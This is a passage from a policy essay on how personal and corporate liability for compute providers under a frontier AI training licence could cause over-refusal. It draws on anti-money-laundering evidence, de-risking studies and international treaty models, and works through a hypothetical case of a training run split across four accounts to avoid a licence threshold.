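For example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transactions are money laundering and that appearances are right 90 per cent of the time. Then 180 transactions look suspicious, of which 90 are laundering, and 820 look innocent, of which 10 are laundering. If a bank reports only the 180, investigators have a one-in-two chance of finding a crime behind each report.

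Takáts assumes that the government investigates harder when a crime seems more likely. If it uncovers 82 per cent of the laundering in the reported group and 2 per cent in the unreported group, it catches 74 of the 100 launderers.

As the fine rises, the bank will start to report innocent-looking transactions once the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of a report. The expected fine is the chance that such a transaction is laundering after all (10 in 820), multiplied by the chance that the government would catch it without a report (2 per cent), multiplied by the fine. If a report costs $100, the threshold is a fine of $410,000. Above that, the bank reports every transaction, so a report no longer distinguishes one customer from another.

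| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transactions | Share of reports that concern laundering | Launderers caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low to make monitoring worthwhile | Doesn't monitor | 0 | – | 16 |
| About $16,000 to $410,000 | Monitors and reports what looks suspicious | 180 | 50% | 74 |
| Above $410,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 16 |

The very high fine leads to no more launderers being caught than no fine would, and it is more expensive because the bank still pays for monitoring and reports.

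Takáts argues that the fine for failing to report a crime should fall as the harm from the crime rises. The government looks harder for more harmful crimes, so it is more likely to catch a bank that failed to report one. Lowering the fine offsets this and keeps the bank from reporting everything. Somebody drafting a law on dangerous AI models would probably be inclined to raise the fine instead. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report to discourage weak ones. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so the industry would be no poorer.

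In the model, the fine falls on the bank rather than on a person. A smaller penalty could cause the same problem if it fell on an officer, because the employer pays the $100 that a report costs.

Still, two of the model's assumptions fit frontier training poorly. It assumes that banks file too many reports for the government to pursue them all, and that the government cannot tell from a short form how worried a bank was. An authority that received a few dozen reports a year about very large orders could read them all and call the provider about each one. If a law also covered small clusters, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would, the useful reports would again be diluted by the rest.

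American data up to 2004 fit the theory. Takáts reports that FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports filed by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions seemed to be filing reports to stay out of trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But the figures are national totals, and the attacks of September 2001 changed what banks, investigators and prosecutors were looking for during the same period. Prosecutions could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the quality of reports.

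### What Italian banks did under pressure

A closer test is *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of Italy paper covering 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them. The paper compares the change in each inspected bank's reports, from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after, with the change at uninspected banks. It gives more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones.

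Inspected banks filed about 18 per cent more reports than they otherwise would have. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, scores each one for risk. On average, an inspected bank filed 1.6 more low-risk reports and 1.7 more high-risk reports per quarter, and the share of reports rated high-risk did not change measurably. If the banks had merely been protecting themselves, most of the extra reports should have been low-risk.

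The increase came mainly from banks where the inspection led to formal action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Banks that passed their inspection hardly changed. This suggests that supervisors were correcting banks that had reported too little.

Less reassuringly, reports that the banks themselves rated high-risk rose by 17 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for those they rated low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either had become better at spotting serious cases or wanted to appear better at it.

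These results count against the idea that pressure produces only worthless reports. They don't refute Takáts's model, in which moderate fines improve reporting and only excessive ones make it worse, because the Italian penalties may have been moderate. The authorities could fine a bank, its managers or its employees, and the study does not distinguish between these penalties.

*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) suggests that reporting looked worse in the years just before. From 2009, Italy expected banks to judge the risk of each transaction for themselves instead of applying fixed criteria. The number of reports grew faster than banking business in every year to 2012. The intelligence unit dismissed reports equal to 7.5 per cent of the number it analysed in 2008 and 20.7 per cent in 2009.

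Dismissals then fell to 4 per cent in 2011, but that year the intelligence unit analysed 37 per cent fewer reports than it received from financial firms. A new computer system helped to cut the gap to 7.5 per cent in 2012.

dalla Pellegrina and colleagues conclude that banks were asking for less evidence before they reported a customer. Their measure of this is weak, because they calculate it from the number of reports relative to recorded crimes, so it falls automatically whenever reports rise faster than crime. They also conclude that banks missed fewer launderers, but they infer this from a theoretical model and could not observe it.

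The comparison between inspected and uninspected banks is better evidence of what enforcement does. The earlier figures are more useful as a guide to the first years of a new duty, when staff have to make judgements without precedents. An authority that starts issuing training licences should probably expect many weak reports and a backlog at first.

### Who lost their bank accounts, and why

De-risking, in which banks drop customers they consider too risky, does more immediate damage than reporting, since a customer whom a bank reports may keep the account and never know. The FCA commissioned *Drivers & Impacts of Derisking* (Artingstall, Dove and colleagues, 2016), which drew on interviews with banks and affected customers. Two large British banks were together closing about 1,000 personal and 600 business accounts a month because the customers carried more risk than the banks would accept.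 In a survey by the pawnbrokers' trade association, more than 40 per cent of members had lost an account. Money-transfer firms, new payment companies, small defence suppliers and charities also had trouble with banks, and small firms were more likely to lose their accounts than large ones in the same industry.

The banks said they judged each customer individually, and the researchers found no stated policy of refusing a whole sector because of money laundering. But the banks scored customers on the same few characteristics, such as country, line of business and the services they used. Staff had to drop any customer above a certain score unless they could show that the customer was safer than others of the same type. Customers in the same line of business therefore tended to lose their accounts together, much as they would have under a ban.

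Cost explains part of this. At one large bank, the back office spent £1 to £2 on a routine check of a new personal customer, but more than £100 if the case went to a senior expert. An outside investigator's report cost £7,000 to £20,000. Banks had little interest in charging risky customers more to cover these costs, even when the customers might have been willing to pay.

Interviewees also suggested personal liability as a reason for caution. They mentioned the senior managers regime and a belief that regulators would increasingly pursue individuals. The study came out in February 2016, a month before the regime began, so this is evidence only of what people expected.

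The U.S. Treasury (2023) consulted more than three dozen organisations for its de-risking strategy and concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. But regulation affects profitability. According to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, the calculation includes the cost of meeting compliance duties for each customer. A bank that drops a charity as "unprofitable" may mean that the compliance checks cost more than the account earns.

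In *Heat versus Light*, Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021) are more sceptical that anti-money-laundering rules are to blame. They studied correspondent banking, in which one bank makes payments on behalf of a bank in another country. The number of active correspondents fell by 22 per cent between 2011 and 2019, but the fall began before the very large fines of later years. Payment messages rose by about 45 per cent over the same period.

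In a World Bank survey, 95 per cent of large international banks cited concern about money laundering and terrorist financing as a reason for the decline. Only 48 per cent of banking authorities and 19 per cent of local and regional banks agreed. Large banks have an interest in blaming regulation, but they also know best why they closed the accounts.

The argument about timing is persuasive but limited, because the data don't cover the years before 2011. Total payments can also grow while particular customers fare worse. Nance and colleagues themselves report a survey in which two-thirds of American non-profits with international work had faced obstacles at their banks, though only 15 per cent faced them regularly.

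They also point out that the largest fines punished years of serious violations, not a single mistaken account. British and American regulators had told banks much the same thing, but Artingstall and colleagues found no evidence that this reassurance changed the banks' behaviour. In terms of the refusal rule, people act on the value of q they fear, which may be far higher than the true value.

### Three reasons to refuse the same customer

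Compliance cost, fines on the firm and personal liability would each exclude somewhat different customers from a compute provider.

Suppose a start-up places a $200,000 order that would earn the provider $50,000 before checks. If the checks cost $60,000, the provider would turn the order down even if the law punished nobody. So cost alone excludes small customers who are difficult to check.

If the provider in the $108 million order faces a $1 billion fine and a one-in-five chance of discovery, its expected fine exceeds its $27 million profit once the chance of an unlicensed run passes 13.5 per cent. The compliance officer, who stands to lose $2 million under strict liability, refuses the order if that chance is above 5 per cent. Personal liability therefore shuts out customers between 5 and 13.5 per cent, whom the provider would otherwise accept.

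None of the studies cited here isolates that group. Artingstall and colleagues collected reasons from people who faced all three pressures at once. The US Treasury counts compliance cost as part of profitability, and Nance and colleagues examine fines on banks. The Italian studies count reports rather than refusals. The interviews that mentioned defensive managers under the SM&CR don't include how many customers were refused.

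A researcher could better estimate the effect of personal liability by comparing firms where the compliance officer's refusal is final with firms where the head of the business can overrule it. If personal liability matters, then when penalties on individuals increase, closures should rise more at firms where the officer's refusal is final. Until somebody does this, the safest conclusion is that personal liability probably adds to over-refusal, by an unknown amount.

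### Who would struggle to rent computing power?

Most customers would never notice a licence check, because their orders would be far below the threshold. The ones at risk would be large, lawful customers whom a provider finds hard to verify. The likely candidates, by inference from banking and from what providers can see, are:

- New companies that order a large cluster before they have any record with the provider.
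- Companies with foreign or complicated ownership, even when they hold a valid licence.
- Resellers, because the provider cannot see who finally uses the chips. Banks avoided money-transfer firms for a similar reason.
- Hospitals, defence contractors and others who cannot fully explain what they are computing.
- Companies that serve a finished model to many users, or run large scientific simulations, if their use of the chips resembles training.

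Automated monitoring could make the last problem worse. Suppose a provider has 200 large customers, four of whom are training without a licence, and its software misjudges one customer in twenty. It would flag nearly all of the four unlicensed customers and about ten of the 196 lawful ones, so roughly 70 per cent of the flagged customers would be lawful. An officer who refused every flagged customer would wrongly turn away about ten companies and still have a good record with the authority.

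The largest AI developers are less likely to be turned away. Providers are reluctant to lose customers who spend so much, and developers with their own data centres do not need an outside provider. Turning away lawful customers could therefore strengthen the companies that already lead the field.

A refused customer would also have few other providers to turn to. British charities found that one bank's refusal damaged their chances at the next. Artingstall and colleagues describe a "cascade" in which large banks told smaller ones which types of customer they didn't want to handle, and the smaller banks complied for fear of losing the relationship. Small compute providers that resell capacity from a large one could come under the same pressure. Some refused customers would go to providers in countries that require no checks, and a licensing authority would then know less about them.

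### Remedies

**Written reasons** would help customers who could easily fix the problem. In the British study, many customers received only a form letter that mentioned the bank's "risk appetite" and didn't say how they could keep the account. Banks sometimes can't legally explain a decision, and a detailed explanation can teach a criminal what to hide. A compute provider could often give a harmless and useful reason, such as that the order could exceed the number of operations on the licence. But having to give reasons doesn't reduce the officer's own risk, so a frightened officer will still refuse and will find a respectable reason to give.

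An appeal inside the company has the same weakness if the person who hears it faces the same penalty. Some British banks had a formal appeals process, yet customers still complained of closures with no discussion. An outside body could do more if officers could not later be punished for following its decisions. It would have to decide quickly, because a developer that has raised money for a 90-day training run cannot wait six months for permission to begin.

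Customers already using the chips need a different kind of protection. According to Orrick (2023), the US Treasury suggested that banks look for ways to give charities and money-service businesses longer notice before closing their accounts. Longer notice would be risky for a compute provider, because 60 days would let a customer finish two-thirds of a 90-day training run. It would be better to stop the run and save the partly trained model, so that a customer who turned out to be innocent could resume from the same point.

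**An advance ruling** would reduce the officer's doubt. Before signing, the provider would send the order to the licensing authority and ask whether the licence covered it. If the answer cut the chance of an unlicensed run from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the officer's expected loss in the $2 million example would fall from $40,000 to $4,000, and accepting the order would become the better choice. Frontier orders would be few enough for an authority to answer each one.

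The ruling could not guarantee what the customer would do after the run began. The officials issuing it would also have reasons to be cautious, since the public would blame them for a bad approval but hardly notice a bad refusal. A deadline for the ruling would help, especially if the officer were protected from punishment when the authority missed it.

**Protection for good-faith decisions** makes a careful officer less likely to suffer for somebody else's deception. In the same example, if an authority still wrongly punished one careful officer in four, replacing strict liability with a reasonable-steps standard would cut the expected loss to $10,000, which would be enough to change the decision. Takáts similarly suggests a "safe harbour", a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well.

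The protection has to be legally binding, because the regulators' reassurances achieved little. It also has to cover every authority that the officer fears. British bankers worried about American regulators and courts, which British promises could not bind, and large cloud companies operate in even more countries than many banks. If the protection were unconditional, officers would have little reason to check customers. The law could limit it to officers who had carried out a short list of steps, such as confirming the licence with the licensing authority and comparing it with the chip order.

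Penalties for unjustified refusal would discourage officers from turning away lawful customers. If wrongly refused customers won one case in four, a personal penalty of just over $80,000 would outweigh the officer's $20,000 advantage from refusing. But the officer could then be punished for either accepting or refusing a customer, and would want much higher pay to take the job. Some officers would also accept customers they should have refused. For frontier training, that is worse than refusing a lawful customer, because a provider can apologise for a wrongful refusal and start the run late, but it may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous model.

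Any penalty would do less damage if it fell on the company, as Takáts's reporting fee does. If a provider paid a modest fee each time it refused a customer with a confirmed licence, it would have a reason to review those refusals, including small ones that no executive would otherwise notice.

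## How could an international training licence place responsibility on named people?

A treaty on frontier training would bind governments, and each government would then have to pass a law that applied to the staff of compute providers. International bodies already use this method in banking, chemical weapons control and civil aviation, though what they ask states to do about individuals varies.

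### Penalties, crimes and a named executive

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under its Recommendation 35, countries should have effective, proportionate and dissuasive sanctions for firms that break the rules, and should be able to apply them to directors and senior management too. The sanctions may be criminal, civil or administrative. The Recommendation sets no fault standard, so the United States can fine an officer for recklessness while the UK judges a manager on whether they took reasonable steps. A World Bank guide, in *Examples of Enforcement Measures and Sanctions in Some Jurisdictions*, adds controlling owners and other employees to the people who may be sanctioned. Including controlling owners would matter for training licences where an AI developer owns the data centre.

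FATF's Recommendations are not a treaty. *Soft Law, Hard Consequences* (Bello, 2026) examines how they shape national law despite being non-binding and unevenly enforced. Much of the pressure on countries to comply comes from FATF's public grades and its lists of countries with weak controls, since foreign banks may treat business from a listed country as risky.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds its members. Article VII (text on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu) requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids the state to do. The state must enact criminal law for this purpose, so fining companies alone would not be enough, and that law must also cover its nationals wherever they are.

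The Convention also forbids helping anyone to do a prohibited act. If a training treaty copied that rule along with Article VII, a data-centre manager who knowingly hosted an unlicensed run could commit a crime without training anything. The Convention leaves sentences and fault standards to each state, and some have gone into more detail. According to the contents list in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)*, Botswana's act has a section under which superior orders are no defence. A similar section in a licensing law would stop a sales manager from pleading that the chief executive had insisted on the deal.

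Aviation rules assign responsibility for safety according to a person's position in the company. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets its rules on safety management in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention. Airlines and other aviation companies covered by the annex must identify an "accountable executive", one person who answers for the company's safety management system whatever other jobs that person holds. They must also document which managers have authority to accept which risks. US rules add that the accountable executive must control the money and staff that the operation needs, so the post usually goes to the chief executive. A safety manager runs the system from day to day, but the executive remains accountable for it.

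Annex 19 sets no penalty for an accountable executive who fails in that role. Its method still suits training licences better than that of the chemical weapons ban, because an airline, like a licensed developer, is doing something lawful under conditions. A treaty could combine all three methods by requiring a named executive at each provider, sanctioning managers who neglect their duties and making deliberate violations a crime.

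### Grading a government

A government that signs such a treaty may never pass the law, or may pass it and then not use it. FATF deals with this through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries and international bodies visit a country and grade both how far its laws meet the 40 Recommendations and how well its system works in practice, measured against 11 outcomes. In the current round, assessors give more weight to results, and relevant countries receive a list of key actions to complete by a deadline (FATF, 2026).

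FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, grading the system as it stood during the assessors' visit in March 2026. According to Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, the United States scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes, and its laws complied fully or largely with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. It scored low on supervising lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents, and on the transparency of company ownership. Its ownership grade had also been low in FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016).

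The ownership rating matters for training licences because a provider has to find out who is behind a customer. In January 2024 the United States began requiring most companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, from non-compliant to largely compliant. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies, and the rating has now fallen to partially compliant. According to Pycraft, the assessors estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would still have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover. FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption, and it plans to delete the data it holds on US persons.

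So a government can earn a better grade by passing a law and then repeal most of it before the next inspection. The assessors noticed this and want the exemption for US persons removed, but the immediate consequence is mild. The United States enters "enhanced follow-up", which means it must report its progress to FATF and has three years to complete the listed actions. It does not join the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The Treasury had already announced the evaluation in November as recognition that the US system was effective, while *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) presented it as a report of failure, and the grades give some support to both readings.

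None of FATF's 11 outcomes is specifically about whether individuals are held responsible. Inspectors under a training treaty could examine this more directly by picking a past order at a provider, asking who had the duty to check it, and finding out what happened to that person if the check failed.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, tracks whether states have passed the necessary laws. In the treaty's early years, the OPCW reported that only 18 of the national laws it had reviewed covered nationals abroad. According to OPCW (2025), 166 of the 193 member states had reported passing implementing laws by 31 July 2025, only two more than a year earlier. Of these, 130 had laws covering all the initial measures. The other 63 member states had an incomplete law or none, 28 years after the treaty took effect.

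Many of those gaps may do little harm. The OPCW explains that a state with hardly any chemical industry can run its national authority with one or two people in an existing ministry. Frontier training is also concentrated in a few places, so a treaty could achieve much of its purpose once the countries with the largest data centres had passed laws. But chips are easier to move than chemical plants, and a provider could avoid the rules by building its next data centre in a country that had not passed such laws.

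### Managers whom the law cannot reach

A state can normally punish what people do on its territory and, if its law provides for this, what its own nationals do abroad. Hong Kong's chemical weapons bill extended the ban to acts abroad by Chinese nationals who were permanent residents of Hong Kong, according to a Legislative Council brief. That clause would not have covered a foreigner who lived in Hong Kong and acted elsewhere. A training treaty written the same way would not cover a manager from a non-member country who worked at a data centre in another non-member country, even if the customer and the parent company were in member states.

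Extradition is slow and often impossible. Treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so extradition can't be used to enforce an administrative fine or a ban from a role. China and Brazil, among others, do not hand over their own citizens. An extradition request can also start a long diplomatic dispute, which few governments would want over a compliance officer. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. She fought extradition for almost three years and went home in September 2021 after an agreement with US prosecutors, without a trial. China detained two Canadians within days of her arrest and released them when she left.

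One remedy is a duty to extradite or prosecute. Under the 1970 Hague Convention on aircraft hijacking, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite that person or submit the case to its own prosecutors. A training treaty could include the same duty, though a government that did not want a conviction could still bring a weak case.

A provider might also appoint a nominee officer, who holds the title and signs the papers while somebody else makes the decisions. The nominee can then take the punishment, and may have been paid to do so. The US aviation test is useful here because it depends on whether the person controls the money and the staff. British company law treats someone whose instructions the directors usually follow as a "shadow director", with or without a title. A licensing law could likewise place the duty on anyone who in practice decides which orders the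 provider accepts. Proving who decides would take emails or witnesses, and poor ownership records make a hidden controller harder to find.

State-owned operators are the hardest case for personal liability. In January 2018 a New York jury convicted Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of the Turkish state bank Halkbank, of helping Iran evade US sanctions. He served his sentence and returned to Turkey in July 2019, and by October he was running the Istanbul stock exchange. A government that wants an unlicensed training run can protect or reward the manager who hosts it, and it will not prosecute. Personal liability is therefore of little use in such cases. Inspection is more useful, and the chemical weapons treaty allows for it, since OPCW verification covers government facilities as well as private ones.

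### A run split across four accounts

*The following case is hypothetical, and the judgements about it are analysis, not reported fact.*

Suppose that a treaty requires a licence for any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more. A developer without a licence wants to carry out a run of that size in 90 days. Its chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training uses 40 per cent of that speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the arithmetic is:

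- Operations per chip-day: 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 86,400 = 3.456 × 10¹⁹
- Chip-days needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.456 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.89 million
- Chips needed for 90 days: 2.89 million ÷ 90 ≈ 32,150

The developer orders 32,400 chips, which leaves a small margin, through four companies that appear to be unrelated. Each opens an account with the same provider and orders 8,100 chips. Two of the companies do so in country A, where the provider has its headquarters, and two in country B. Both countries belong to the treaty.

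| What somebody adds up | Chips | Chip-days | Operations at 40% of full speed | Operations at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 8,100 | 729,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Both accounts in one country | 16,200 | 1,458,000 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| All four accounts | 32,400 | 2,916,000 | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

If the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, only the total for all four accounts exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold. At 39 per cent, even that total would fall just below it, and the run would need no licence. Nobody can know the true percentage before training starts, so in this example the licensing authority tells providers to use 40 per cent.

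At the standard price of $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the four orders are worth $175 million. Each of three people at the provider has part of the information.

A buyer emailed the sales manager, who works in country B, to ask the price of 32,400 chips for one training job. The manager replied that a job of that size would need a licence. A week later the same buyer placed four orders under four names, and the manager recorded them as separate customers and took the commission.

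The compliance officer at headquarters noticed that the two accounts in country A had the same owner. The officer added their totals, got 5.0 × 10²⁵ and asked the customer whether it had related accounts anywhere else. The customer signed a false statement that it had none. The officer also asked the office in country B, which replied that it could not search its accounts for links to customers elsewhere.

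Eight months earlier, the compliance officer had written to the chief executive about this weakness and requested a search system covering both countries, at a cost of $2 million a year. The chief executive had refused because the system would delay sales. It would have connected the four accounts, because they all paid from the same bank account.

### Who would be liable

The provider hosted the run, so this comparison assumes that it pays a fine under all four rules. The rules differ in how they treat individuals. The third assigns duties in advance: sales managers must record any link they know of between customers, the compliance officer must add up linked accounts and check for a licence, and the chief executive must give the officer adequate staff, data and powers. Under the fourth, the law names whoever holds the posts of chief executive and compliance officer as responsible.

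| Rule | Sales manager | Compliance officer | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm liability only | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Wilful failure | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Reasonable steps with assigned duties | Liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Strict liability for named posts | Not liable | Liable | Liable |

**Firm liability only** leaves discipline to the provider. If the provider keeps a quarter of the price as profit, it gains about $44 million, so at a one-in-five chance of discovery the fine would have to exceed $219 million to outweigh that gain. The chance may well be lower, because each country's records show only half the run. The provider would probably dismiss the sales manager once the facts came out. Its board might not act against the chief executive, whose refusal to pay for the search system looked like ordinary cost control at the time.

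A rule against **wilful failure** makes the sales manager liable, because the manager knew that the job needed a licence and then helped to disguise it. The first email makes this easy to prove. If the buyer had telephoned instead, prosecutors would need the buyer's testimony, and the buyer might be in a third country. The chief executive is not liable under this rule, because being warned about a weak system is not the same as knowing about a particular run. A prosecutor might try to prove recklessness, but that is a different standard. The rule also gives the chief executive a reason to avoid hearing about individual orders.

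Under **reasonable steps with assigned duties**, the chief executive is liable for refusing a system that was cheap compared with the orders at stake. Like Haider at MoneyGram, the chief executive had authority and a specific warning, and did not act. The sales manager is liable for hiding the link. The compliance officer is the hardest case. The officer did the required calculation, asked the customer and the other office, and had already requested the system that the chief executive refused. That should be enough to avoid liability, unless the officer could have found the link without the system. An authority could argue that two accounts with one owner and the same start date were suspicious enough to justify holding both orders until somebody had searched the accounts in country B by hand.

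**Strict liability** gives the oddest result, because it punishes the compliance officer, who tried to prevent the problem, and spares the sales manager, who helped create it but holds no named post. A law could also name the head of sales, but it would then punish them for something a subordinate hid. Strict liability does give the chief executive a motive to pay for better checks, since fewer unlicensed runs would mean fewer penalties. The compliance officer is in a worse position because they cannot approve the budget.

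Every rule works badly if the developer instead uses two unrelated providers, one in each country. Each provider would host 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations, and no employee of either could calculate the run's total, so punishing somebody at each provider for missing it would be pointless. Only the licensing authorities could see the total, and only if providers reported large orders and the two countries shared the reports.

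If providers had to report every order above 10²⁵ operations, a customer would need at least ten accounts to hide a run of 10²⁶. An order of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, so the number of reports should stay manageable. The treaty could also make it a crime in itself to split a run to avoid the threshold. US banking law already makes it a crime to break up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. A court could then convict the sales manager without having to decide whether the chips ran at 39 or 40 per cent of full speed.

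### Whom to name, and what powers they need

The case suggests naming at least two people at each provider. If the law named only the compliance officer, the chief executive could refuse to pay for checks without personal risk. If it named only the chief executive, the officer would have less reason to look closely at a file that seemed complete. The named executive should be someone who controls budgets and staff, as an airline's accountable executive does, in every country where the provider has large clusters.

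The licence could also name a third person, a manager resident in each country, whom local courts could hold liable. Headquarters could then easily hire a scapegoat for the role, so the local manager's duty should cover only what they can control, such as keeping accurate customer records and shutting down a cluster when ordered to.

The compliance officer needs access to orders from every country and the power to hold an order or stop a run. In the split-run case, the officer had neither for country B. A provider might reasonably want the chief executive to be able to overrule a hold, since a mistaken hold could cost $175 million in lost orders. The law could allow this if the chief executive gave the instruction in writing and took over responsibility for the decision. An officer without this access and power should be responsible only for checking what they can see and reporting any gaps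 in their access.

Country B's confidentiality law might forbid the local office to send customer data abroad, and more funding from the chief executive would not have solved that problem. The two governments would have to solve it in the treaty, for example by letting offices exchange details of a customer's owners, payment account and chip-days without the rest of the file.

### Matching the penalty to the fault

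Fines suit the reasonable-steps standard because an authority can adjust them to the seriousness of the failure and repay them if its decision turns out to be wrong. In the split-run case, the chief executive would pay a fine. The authority would need a rule barring employers from reimbursing fines, and it might struggle to collect from someone who had moved abroad.

Recklessness or repeated failures to take reasonable steps would justify a ban, but a single poor decision should not. A ban would be easier to defend if the chief executive had refused a second request after a near miss. One advantage of a ban is that no insurer or employer can bear it on the manager's behalf. But treaty members would have to recognise each other's bans, or a manager barred in country A could take the same job in country B. A ban would also have little effect on a nominee with no career in the industry.

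Only wilful violations should carry a prison sentence. Knowingly hosting an unlicensed run, helping to split one, and lying to the authority or to the compliance officer would all be suitable crimes. Requiring wilfulness is fairer, and it is also practical because countries are more likely to agree that deliberate deception is a crime than that poor supervision is one, and extradition depends on that agreement. Even then, if the sales manager is a citizen of country B and country B does not extradite its citizens, country A can only send the evidence and ask country B to prosecute.

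Strict liability fits the company better than any individual, because the company can absorb the cost and change its own systems.

How the authority counts operations also affects how much anyone's fault matters. If it had told providers to assume full speed, the officer's total for country A would have been 1.3 × 10²⁶ instead of 5.0 × 10²⁵, and the provider would have had to ask for a licence before accepting the two orders. Under that rule, however, lawful customers planning runs less than half the threshold would have to prove that they needed no licence. An advance ruling from the authority would limit their delay.

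### The record a careful officer would need

Under a reasonable-steps rule, the compliance officer's defence depends on evidence from before the run was discovered. For the two orders in country A, the file should contain:

- the number and speed of the chips, the rental period, the assumed utilisation and the resulting total, with the full-speed total beside it
- the licence and the authority's confirmation of it, or the reason why the order needed none
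- the names, owners and payment accounts that staff searched for links, and the countries the search did not cover
- the customer's signed statement about related accounts
- each doubt that remained, whom the officer asked about it, and the answer
- who approved the order, and whether anybody overruled a hold
- a check during the run that compared actual use with the order

Most of this would fit on two pages. The entry on countries not searched is the most useful here, because it shows that the officer knew where the gap was and had asked the chief executive to close it, but an anxious officer might be tempted to leave it out. The law could require the chief executive to answer such a request in writing within 30 days, and failing to answer would then count against the executive.

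The officer also needs access to the file after leaving the company. The developer may release its model a year or more after training, and a provider facing a large fine has a motive to blame a former employee. A dated copy filed with the licensing authority would prevent either side from altering the record. Providers would want that copy encrypted because it would show what their largest customers were buying.

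A frank record can also incriminate its author, as the SolarWinds security chief's presentations nearly did. Pilots and engineers who report their own mistakes face the same risk, so ICAO's Annex 19 requires states to protect voluntary safety reports from use in disciplinary or legal proceedings against employees, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A licensing law could protect an officer's warnings in the same way. The authority could use the $2 million request to prove what the chief executive knew, but could not punish the officer for admitting that the search was incomplete.
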